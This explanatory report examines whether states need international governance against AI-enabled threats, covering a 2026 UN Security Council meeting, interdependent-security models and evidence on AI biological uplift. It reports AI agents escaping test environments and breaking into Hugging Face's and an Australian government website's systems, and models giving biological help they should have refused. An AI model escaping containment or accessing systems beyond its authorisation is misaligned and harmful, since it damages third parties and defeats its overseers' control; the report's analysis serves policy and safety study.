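# Does national security against AI-enabled threats require international governance?

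## What does the question ask?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can help people build biological weapons and break into computers, and some systems have taken actions that their operators never authorised. In each case, activity in one country can cause harm in another. A state can respond on its own, with defences, regulation and threats of retaliation. It can also seek international governance, meaning rules or procedures, shared by two or more states, that set out what each state is expected to do and provide some way to check whether it does so. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the measures a state takes on its own are enough.

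The United Nations Security Council took up the dispute on 23 September 2026. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting during the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. The Council had met on AI in 2023 and 2024, but Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, described this as the first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Four outsiders briefed the members: Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI; Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI; and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI.

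They spoke after several AI security incidents that summer. In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. (An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

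Amodei made the most specific requests. According to Zee News, he wanted states to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and for verification, which means using evidence to check whether a commitment is kept. He also wanted common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of human control, and a system for notifying countries of AI incidents that threaten global security.

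Altman's requests were more general. He told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people should shape them. Arab News reported him saying that this would take international cooperation, including between countries that compete. Delangue asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, according to dpa-AFX. But he said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he defended open-source models as a remedy.

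Bengio went furthest, calling for licensing of frontier AI and, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, for binding international frameworks in place of corporate self-regulation. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race. Altman partly agreed, saying that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. If both men are right, decisions by a handful of firms, or laws in the few countries that host them, could reduce some of the danger, and a worldwide treaty would be only one of several ways to do so.

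The governments then responded, taking different positions. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global governance mechanism, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that the Security Council should be involved because AI makes dual-use expertise, knowledge that serves both peaceful and harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

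Ed Miliband, the British Foreign Secretary, agreed that governments could not leave the matter to companies. His speech, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), has three main parts: rigorous testing of frontier models, government access to what the companies are doing, and resilience, by which he meant stronger cyber defences and better protection of infrastructure and finance. He said Britain would also work towards a single set of global principles and standards, and would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Much of this is work a state does at home. Miliband argued that resilience was needed because even testing every model would not prevent all misuse.

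China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also spent a good part of his speech on access to the technology, as dpa-AFX reported in *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Fu accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead, and argued that rival blocs would produce fragmented and incompatible technical standards and so endanger global security. He presented shared rules and shared access as linked, promoting open-source development and inviting other countries to join China's own initiative for global AI governance.

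Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control "superintelligence", the word President Trump had adopted for AI the day before. Each country should legislate for its own people, he said, in remarks reported by A News in *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He accepted international dialogue, provided it did not drift towards global governance. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he also said that at home the United States was testing new capabilities with the frontier laboratories, setting up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, and clarifying which existing laws cover harmful uses. Russia's deputy ambassador put human control of AI first but, like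 Kratsios, wanted each state to make its own decisions about controls.

So the speakers largely shared a concern but disagreed about the remedy. Their agreement on the concern was not complete. Trump had mocked the gravest warnings in his own speech to the General Assembly, and Kratsios praised people who refuse to let fear rule them. Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, also objected to narratives based on fear. Still, a government that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities has accepted that they might exist. Kratsios disputed who should have control. Even there, the division is less sharp than his language suggests, because his government was at the same time discussing with China a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, which could itself be a modest form of international governance.

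None of these statements is evidence about how much states depend on each other, and each is convenient for the person who made it. Common testing standards would bind Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. The United States, which Trump described as well ahead of China, has the most to lose from a limit on the most advanced AI, and China gains if the leader has to share. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour he described. These interests do not make the positions wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence outside the chamber.

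### What states would be governing

Controls are everything that a developer or a government does to keep an AI system from causing serious harm, including access limits, security against theft, monitoring and law. Safeguards are the controls that a developer builds into or around a model to refuse, block or flag dangerous requests. A developer can have good safeguards but poor controls overall, for instance if a thief could copy the model and remove the safeguards.

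A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. If anyone can download them, the model is called open-weight, and its maker can neither recall it nor enforce safeguards on it. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, its home government can regulate the company for as long as the model is in use. Once a company has published the parameters, the precautions that matter are mostly those it took before release.

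Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Governments can use it as a rough measure of which models are large enough for a rule to cover.

Stricter safeguards do not always improve security. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted, as The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a common rule requiring every model to refuse certain cyber tasks could leave a defender without the tools it needs. More precautions abroad therefore do not necessarily mean more security at home.

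### Three readings of "requires"

"National security requires international governance" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

On the strict reading, no state can reach tolerable security without international governance. Amodei came close to this when he told the Council that no nation could manage the problem alone, as did Bengio when he spoke of a threat that none of the Council's members could contain by itself. To support this demanding claim, one would have to find a harm that starts abroad, that still gets through at an intolerable rate after a state has done everything it reasonably can at home, and that foreign governments would not prevent on their own initiative. If every government with a dangerous laboratory would restrain it anyway to protect its own citizens, other states would depend on those precautions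 but would not need an agreement to get them.

The strict reading is also universal, so a single state that could protect itself alone would refute it. The United States hosts several of the leading developers and can regulate them directly. Australia cannot, so a claim restricted to states like Australia might be true even if the universal claim is false. The strict reading also depends on how much risk counts as "tolerable". States already live with some risk from epidemics, crime and espionage, and a standard of zero risk would make the strict reading true of almost any threat and therefore uninformative.

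The cost reading makes a weaker claim, that a state can reach tolerable security without international governance, but only with a much greater burden. Assessing it requires comparing the burdens of acting alone and cooperating. Acting alone might mean hardening every hospital and power company against attack, watching the population more closely, or cutting off foreign software and losing its benefits. Cooperating takes time in negotiation, lets inspectors into places that hold commercial or military secrets, and perhaps slows progress for the leading states. Relevant evidence includes what defences cost, how well they work, and how much of that spending precautions abroad would make unnecessary. A catastrophe is little evidence either way unless we also know what would have prevented it and who would have borne the burden.

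On the optional reading, governance would help, but a state could do without it and lose little. This would be right if national rules were already converging, if fear of liability or of losing customers led companies to take most of the important precautions, or if domestic defences stopped nearly every threat. Kratsios's proposal that international bodies share best practices and help states build domestic capacity fits this reading. His wider position lies outside all three readings, since he described new global structures as a constraint on development that the world would be better off without. That possibility is also worth considering, because an agreement could reduce security if it bound careful states while careless ones ignored it, or if it restricted defenders more than attackers.

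The answer under each of the three readings may vary by threat. If governance is strictly necessary against one threat but only convenient against another, a single verdict on "AI risk" would be misleading.

### Need and feasibility

Whether states need governance is also a separate question from whether they can get it. The American refusal is strong evidence about what the Security Council could have agreed in September 2026, but it is no evidence about whether American security depends on precautions in other countries. It is just as common to make the opposite mistake and conclude from a grave danger that an agreement must be achievable. States may need an agreement that their rivals will never sign, or whose terms nobody can check. They would then have to spend more on defence, accept more risk, or work with whichever partners are willing.

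Amodei's advice to start with agreements that every state can support is about feasibility. A modest agreement might build habits that a more demanding one could use later. But an agreement that every state signs readily may change little of what any of them does, and this could be true of a ban on AI-made biological weapons unless it came with the verification that he also asked for. How easy an agreement is to sign has to be judged separately from how much it adds to security, and easier agreements may well add less.

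### Four questions for each threat

How far a state depends on others can be worked out, at least roughly, by putting the same four questions to each threat.

1. Where does the harm start? The developer, the computers that run the model and the person who misuses it may be in three different countries, and sometimes, as in the July incident, nobody intended an attack at all.
2. How does it reach another state? An infection travels with people, whereas an intrusion travels over networks and may arrive within seconds. The route determines how much warning the victim has and whether a border is any use.
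3. How much can defence at home stop? This covers prevention, detection and recovery, and the answer should include the price.
4. Which foreign precautions matter, and whose? It makes a large difference whether a state needs two governments to act or nearly two hundred.

A state's security depends heavily on other states' precautions only if the harm can start abroad, reach that state and get past its defences, and if people abroad could have prevented it. If any of these conditions is only weakly met, the case for dependence is weak too. (A formal model of interdependent security makes this idea exact.) Even when all the conditions are met, they establish only dependence. The case for governance also requires a reason why the foreign precautions would be missing without it.

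A case that became public on the day of the Council's meeting illustrates these questions. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told reporters in New York that an agent developed by OpenAI had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. The developer was American, and the agent reached Australia over the internet. The third question is harder. Better protection of the website might have kept the agent away from the non-public files, and Australia could have paid for that without asking anyone. On the fourth, the most important precautions were OpenAI's: how it confined its agents, how closely it watched them, and how soon it told the people whose systems they had entered. Australia could not write American rules on these precautions, though it could benefit from them.

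## When does one state's security depend on another's precautions?

Economists have modeled the kind of exposure that Australia faced. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) asked whether an airline would pay to screen its passengers' bags if other airlines might not screen theirs. Screening stops bombs that the airline's own passengers check in, but not bombs in bags transferred from other airlines, which the airlines in the model do not inspect. An airline's risk therefore depends on other airlines' precautions as well as its own, which Kunreuther and Heal call interdependent security.

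Heal and Kunreuther had in mind the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. Their more general paper, also called *Interdependent Security* (2004), recounts how terrorists checked the bag containing the bomb in Malta with an airline whose security was minimal. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and again in London. Nobody inspected it at either airport because staff assumed someone had done so in Malta.

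Risk from partners also gives an airline less reason to be careful. Screening fully protects an airline with no partners, but one with careless partners pays the same price and may still lose a plane. If every airline reasons this way, all of them may skip screening, even though they would all be better off if they all screened.

### Two states and one precaution

The model applies to two states if each can take a precaution that stops harm from starting on its territory, such as a law that makes AI developers contain their systems. Let c be the cost of the precaution and L the loss if harm occurs. A state that skips the precaution has a chance p of suffering harm through its own lapse, and the other state then has a chance q of suffering imported harm, meaning harm that arises from weak controls in another state. (Kunreuther and Heal describe q as the chance that an airline passes on a dangerous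 bag it has already accepted, but in their formulas it is the total chance of harm from the other airline.) The two states are identical, choose once and at the same time, and want the lowest expected cost.

The table gives one state's expected cost in each situation, with L = 100, p = 0.2 and q = 0.5. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real risk.

| Who takes the precaution | Expected cost to this state | c = 5 | c = 15 | c = 25 |
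|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | c | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| This state only | c + qL | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| The other state only | pL | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | pL + (1 − p)qL | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Kunreuther and Heal's payoff table contains the same four expressions, subtracted from an airline's income. The last row includes the factor (1 − p) because they assume that a disaster counts only once, so a state that has already suffered the loss through its own lapse loses nothing more from another state's lapse.

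If the other state takes the precaution, a state does better by taking it too whenever c is below pL, which is 20. If the other state does not, c has to be below pL(1 − q), which is 10, because a precaution is worth less to a state that may suffer the loss anyway. Both states do better when both take the precaution than when neither does, as long as c is below 60.

If the precaution costs 5, then, each state takes it whatever the other does, even without an agreement. But a state that acts alone still bears 50 of imported risk, ten times what it spent. This could happen if the other government misjudged the danger or faced a higher cost. Suppose the precaution costs the other state 25. That state skips it and bears 20, while the careful state bears 55. If the careful state paid the other 10 to take the precaution, each would bear only 15. So even in the easiest case, money or technical help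 may be useful, and one government can offer it to another without any wider system of rules.

If the precaution costs 15, two outcomes are stable. Either both states act and each bears 15, or neither acts and each bears 60. In both cases, a state that changed course alone would be worse off. This is an assurance problem: each state would take the precaution if it were confident that the other would too. The states need governance to provide information, because once each can see that the other is acting, acting is in its own interest. At a cost of 15, a state should act if it thinks the other is more likely than not to act. At a cost of 19, it would have to be more than 90% sure. An expensive precaution may therefore require good verification even when neither side wants to cheat.

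At a cost of 25, each state skips the precaution whatever it expects the other to do, and each ends up bearing 60 instead of the 25 it would bear if both took the precaution. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is an enforcement problem, and information does not solve it, because a state that is certain the other is taking the precaution still saves 5 by skipping it. A penalty of more than 5 would make a state take the precaution if it trusted the other to do the same. To make it act whatever it expected, the penalty would have to exceed 15, which matches the result of Kunreuther and Heal's formula for the smallest effective tax.

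A government can impose such a penalty on airlines or order them to screen, as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. States have no government above them to levy a tax. Kunreuther and Heal also considered insurance, legal liability and industry associations, and *Interdependent Security* (2003), the journal version of their model, adds third-party inspections. Liability was weak even among firms. Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which someone had to pay for harm to others caused by failing to invest in protection, and they thought it would often be hard to prove where a bomb had come from. The industry association may be the most useful model for states. An airline association could require its members to refuse transferred bags from any airline that does not screen. States could likewise withhold trade or technology from a country that skips a precaution, though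 this would work only if the country values what they withhold.

The assurance problem depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster counts only once. If losses simply add up, two states that both skip the precaution bear 70 each instead of 60. If the precaution costs 15, a state that acts alone bears 65, which is less than 70, so each state acts whatever the other does and the assurance problem disappears. The enforcement problem remains, and arises at any cost between 20 and 70. Counting the loss once suits a catastrophe so severe that a second would add little. It suits ordinary computer break-ins less well, because two thefts usually do more harm than one. The model leaves out another possible source of assurance problems. A precaution may slow a state down while a rival gains ground, which makes acting alone more costly than acting together.

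### What defence at home changes

The airlines in the model can do nothing about transferred bags, but a state can usually do something about harm that arrives from abroad. The following extension is this report's own and does not come from Kunreuther and Heal. Suppose that defence at home cuts the chance of imported harm from q to rq, where r is the share of the risk that still gets through. If r is 1 the defence is useless, and if r is 0 it is perfect. Replacing q with rq in the formulas gives these results, before counting what the defence costs:

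| Share getting through (r) | Each state acts regardless if c is below | Assurance problem if c is between | Enforcement problem if c is between | Gain to each state from an agreement when c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 and 20 | 20 and 60 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 and 20 | 20 and 40 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 18 and 20 | 20 and 28 | 3 |
| 0 | 20 | no cost | no cost | none |

As home defence blocks more of the imported risk and r falls, the range of costs that create either problem shrinks in proportion. Home defence reduces the damage a careless neighbour can do. It also makes the state's own precaution more worthwhile, because imported harm is less likely to undo its benefit. When less than half the imported risk gets through, each state takes a precaution costing 15 whatever the other does. When the precaution costs 25, an agreement is no longer worthwhile once home defence blocks seven-eighths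 of the imported risk.

However, defence also costs money, and the cost reading of "requires" depends on how much. Suppose that a defence which lets through a fifth of the imported risk costs each state 10. Without an agreement, each state bears 28 in expected losses and 10 for defence, a total of 38. If both took the precaution, which costs 25, neither would need the defence, and each would save 13. But if they would buy the same defence anyway to protect against criminals at home, each would pay 35 under the agreement and save only 3.

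For the strict reading, the important quantity is rqL, the expected loss that still gets through, so a low r is reassuring only if L is not too large. A defence that stops 99% of attempts may be good enough against fraud. Against a harm that could kill millions, the remaining 1% might be intolerable, and the state would then depend on foreign precautions despite its excellent defences.

The extension treats home defence and the precaution as separate measures, but sometimes one measure serves as both. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) uses a similar quantity for the share of transferred risk that gets past a defender's security, and in its model only those who invest in security get the benefit. At the extreme, the measure protects completely, as in Heal and Kunreuther's examples of a fully effective vaccine and the Israeli airline El Al, which inspected transferred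 bags as well as its own. The incentives then reverse, because the more others protect themselves, the less reason a state has to pay for protection. With the numbers above, if such a measure cost between 20 and 60, one state would buy it and the other would not. A state that can buy complete protection does not need an agreement for its own safety, although an agreement might still protect others.

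Removing a danger at its source can nonetheless be cheaper than having everyone guard against it separately. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) compares the two approaches for firms in a supply chain. A food retailer, for example, can test everything its suppliers deliver, or it can share the cost of improving their standards. All the firms in the model had a clear incentive to cooperate when each knew only its own costs. When costs and actions were public, sometimes no division of the costs kept every firm cooperating, because a firm that saw others would act could leave them to pay. Information that solves an assurance problem may therefore make costs harder to share.

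### How many states have to act?

With more than two states, the result depends on how harm spreads. A dangerous bag can destroy only one plane. If q is 0.5, a careful airline's imported risk is 50 with one careless partner and falls towards 39 as the number of careless partners grows, because each bag is less likely to end up on that airline's plane. On a computer network, one compromised machine can endanger all the others, so for the same q the imported risk rises to 75 with two careless neighbours and about 94 with four.

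A state with four careless neighbours would take a precaution alone only if it cost less than 1.25. A precaution costing 5, which each of two states would take whatever the other did, is now worth taking only if enough other states take it too. Kunreuther and Heal show that as the network grows without limit, no precaution with a positive cost is worth taking alone. If they are right, the case for coordination is much stronger for harm that copies itself than for harm that strikes one victim at a time.

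A state's security also depends on how the efforts of different states combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three possibilities in 1983, which Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates with the defence of a city. If the strength of the city wall depends on the builders' combined work, safety depends on total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest section, safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best single effort.

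The same distinctions apply to dangers that states face together. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary from the research organisation Resources for the Future, gives an example of each. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link task, because the disease would have survived if a single country had failed to contain it. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. Limiting climate change depends on total effort, because all countries' emissions add up. Deflecting an asteroid would depend on the best single effort, and one capable country would have reason to do it alone.

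These examples come close to the three cases in the two-state model. Each country has an interest in helping to eradicate a disease as long as all the others do too, which is an assurance problem. Each has an incentive to let others cut emissions, which is an enforcement problem. Deflecting the asteroid may need no agreement, though according to a review of Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, leaders would rather leave the bill to another country that could pay it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the pattern that theory predicts in laboratory experiments, with the least free riding in weakest-link tasks and the most in tasks where only the best single effort counts.

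Weakest-link problems are still hard to solve, even with less free riding. Varian shows that security in these cases depends on the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs, and that when costs differ, adding participants makes the system less reliable. A government may also be willing but unable to act. According to the Resources commentary, it is doubtful that the world could eradicate smallpox today, because the Somali government that helped in the 1970s fell in 1991. Money and expertise might help with that kind of weakness, but a penalty would not.

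In some cases a few participants can lead all the others to change their behavior, which economists call tipping. Heal and Kunreuther illustrate it with three airlines facing a possible loss of 1,000. Screening costs the first two airlines 85 each and the third 200, and the third is the most likely to pass a bomb on to the others. While the third does not screen, screening is worth at most 63 to either of the other two, so nobody screens. The expected losses are 433 each for the first two and 352 for the third. If the third starts to screen, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of the others and both follow, so the three bear costs of 85, 85 and 200 instead. By the paper's formula, a payment of only 38 would persuade the third airline to move first, and the other two would gain many times that amount.

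Heal and Kunreuther define the minimum critical coalition as the smallest group whose precautions would lead everyone else to take precautions too. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that this group consists of the participants who impose the most risk on others and that it is also the cheapest group to persuade. This is encouraging for states because an agreement might begin with the few countries that impose most of the risk on others. If most of the danger came from frontier models, these would be the countries that host the leading developers.

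Tipping works only in an assurance problem. In an enforcement problem, the remaining states keep skipping the precaution however many others take it, so a coalition can reduce the risk but cannot persuade everyone else to follow its example. Heal and Kunreuther also show that no coalition can cause tipping if losses simply add up, because one state's precaution then does not raise the value of another's. Tipping also does not occur when each participant can fully protect itself.

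### When the attacker chooses the target

So far the model has treated the chances p and q as fixed, as if bombs turned up in baggage at random. The main objection is that a deliberate attacker looks for the easiest target. One state's defence may then increase another's risk, whereas in the model precautions only help the neighbours.

Kunreuther and Heal recognised that a burglar alarm can shift risk to the neighbours. If a thief picks one of ten identical houses at random, each faces a one-in-ten chance of being burgled. When one household installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the thief turns to the other nine, whose chance rises to one in nine. A hidden precaution can instead protect others. Thieves could not tell which cars had Lojack, a concealed device for recovering stolen cars, so it made stealing any car riskier. Kunreuther and Heal cite research which found that in high-crime areas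 an extra unit could bring society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost. The owners who paid for the device received less than a tenth of the benefit.

Terrorism provides evidence of displacement on a larger scale. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that in the three years after airports began installing metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell steeply while kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose. The kidnappings caused more casualties than the hijackings. After the United States fortified its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s, attackers struck embassy grounds less often and diplomats outside them more often. The paper also cites research suggesting that terrorist groups move from better-protected countries to less-protected ones.

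These changes were not observed in controlled experiments, so other causes may have contributed. They also do not show that defence was futile, since an attacker who has to settle for a second choice may do less damage, though this did not happen with the kidnappings. But they are good evidence that the number of attacks on a protected target is a poor measure of whether the world has become safer.

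Displacement can lead states to defend themselves too much. Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, model several defenders facing an attacker who studies their defences before striking. When harm at one target does not spread to others, each defender spends more than is best for the group, partly because its spending diverts attacks to the others. When harm does spread, a defender's precautions also protect its neighbours, so defenders may spend too little. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global Terrorism*, conclude that a country puts too much into deterring attacks when terrorists threaten only its interests at home, but too little when they also threaten its people abroad. Countries always do too little against the terrorists themselves, because every threatened country benefits no matter which one acts.

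A deliberate attacker also changes the outcomes of the two-state model. Chan and colleagues assume that the attacker can strike at most one target at a time, that attacking is worthwhile if nobody is protected, and that defence is worth its cost to a target that expects a direct attack. Under these assumptions, no fixed pattern of protection is stable. For example, if everyone invested in protection, the attacker might give up, and some defenders would then stop investing. The division into assurance and enforcement problems may therefore describe accidents better than attacks.

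Displacement can also encourage precautions. Heal and Kunreuther point out that when careful airlines become harder targets, careless ones attract more attacks and have more reason to invest in security, so a coalition may find it easier to get the rest to follow. But some states cannot afford to follow, and they may remain the preferred targets.

The objection therefore changes the case for governance but does not remove it. A state is still affected when its neighbours harden their defences, but it might reasonably ask them to help with its own defences, or to act jointly against the attackers, before asking them to spend more on themselves. Precautions at the source partly avoid this problem, because a developer that contains its systems properly does not send the danger elsewhere. Controls on misuse are more likely to displace the threat, because a person who cannot get help from one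 country's AI models can try another country's. If those are equally capable, the first country's safeguards may add little to anyone's security, including its own.

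## Do AI-enabled biological threats make states depend on one another?

A person who wanted to use an AI model for a biological attack would need advice or a design from the model, then genetic material, a laboratory, and a way to release what they made. If the disease were contagious, travellers would then spread it. These steps can take place in several countries, and at each step someone has a chance to stop the attack.

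A state has little control over the models that people abroad use, which include chatbots and specialised tools that predict or design proteins and genes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the research, cites an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the leading tools that the analysis assessed in detail and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers share no standard for deciding which models to release openly. People who mean harm also use whatever tools are available. According to *Artificial intelligence* (The Irish Times, 2026), University of Cambridge researchers found that militants of the Nigerian group Boko Haram had used AI tools from four American companies and from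 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, including for work on explosives.

Genetic material may be easier to control than AI models because it is physical. Many laboratories order DNA made to a sequence they specify, and some now make it themselves with benchtop machines. A supplier that checks its orders can stop an attack no matter which model produced the design. If a foreign supplier does not check its orders, only its own government can require it to.

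The same is true of laboratories, where the host government decides who may work and under what supervision. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders are a particular risk because they can bypass checks meant for outsiders. A state can influence some foreign laboratories through its research funding. Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the July 2026 American policy on high-risk biology restricts what it calls "International Research of Concern". But the policy gives a laboratory no reason to comply if it does not want American money.

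The final step, the spread of the disease, matters most for interdependence. If a disease does not pass from person to person, the harm stays mostly where the attacker released it. Foreign controls on models and DNA still matter to the victim, but an attack on one country does not automatically harm its neighbours. A contagious disease can cross borders, so where it started soon makes little difference. States then depend on precautions in every country where such an attack could begin, including countries with no AI industry.

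### How much does AI add?

States already depended on one another for protection against disease before AI chatbots existed, because natural epidemics also cross borders. AI strengthens the case for international governance only if it makes a biological attack more likely or more harmful. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the ability people gain from AI beyond what they could do without it.

The most direct evidence on how much AI helps people do laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers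 that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants attempted, without instruction, five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the gap could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though some benefit was more probable. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn how healthy cells look by watching someone handle them.

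The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps, so it may exaggerate what a novice could achieve alone. But the participants were beginners with four hours of training in using the models, which date from mid-2025. A skilled person with a 2026 model might gain much more, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their estimate as a worst case.

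AI looks much more useful in tests done on computers than in the laboratory trial. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2026 study of eight sets of biology tasks found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. In another test, the best model answered 43.8% of specialised troubleshooting questions correctly, while virologists working within their own expertise managed 22.1%. These results are compatible with the trial's, because someone can know the answer and still be unable to carry it out by hand. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains so far are mostly digital, and warn against directly comparing figures from such different studies. But they also cite an analysis arguing that people overstate how much biology depends on practical skill, and that current models can guide a user through difficult work. The disagreement is partly over whether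 better written guidance can replace a teacher, and the trial tested only the guidance available in 2025.

Developers have reached more worrying conclusions about their newer models. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. Both this finding and the trial's could be right, because Anthropic was assessing stronger models and more capable attackers. Anthropic was also judging its own product, although Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* notes that the research organisation SecureBio had reviewed the chemical and biological section of the company's February risk report, the first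 outside review of its kind.

Several developers have applied a lower standard of proof, adding safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of an expert report backed by over 30 countries. A company that waits for a trial to show a clear effect may act too late, but adding safeguards as a precaution is not evidence that the danger is large.

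The safeguards may be unreliable. In July 2026, a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* that leading models, both open-weight and proprietary, often gave biological help they should have refused. This finding concerns refusals and is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the answers. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the team made any of the models' designs in a laboratory.

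In an open letter in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called the evidence "genuinely mixed", according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*. That seems fair. The evidence supports some uplift, probably growing and probably larger for people who already have training and equipment, but it does not show how likely an attack is. The case for international action therefore rests less on a measured effect of AI than on the harm a contagious disease could do if one attacker succeeded.

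### The weakest supplier

The same letter asked Congress to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. A supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the supplier finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This works best when the sequence resembles a known danger. AI can produce unfamiliar sequences that may have the same effects as known ones, so the screening tools also have to improve.

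Screening is a weakest-link problem, because an attacker needs only one supplier willing to fill the order. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. Attackers who chose suppliers at random in proportion to capacity would be screened about four times out of five, but attackers who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid screening entirely. If one supplier refuses a dangerous order, the attacker may therefore place it with a competitor, perhaps in another country.

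Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Hidden car trackers similarly protect cars without them, because thieves cannot tell which cars have one. But secrecy also makes governance harder, because a foreign government may have just as much trouble finding out which suppliers are careless.

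Suppliers have a commercial reason to skip screening. Gammack, whose own company screens orders, writes that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, while a supplier that doesn't screen may win the customer. Among firms, this is an enforcement problem, and some firms are asking for a law to solve it.

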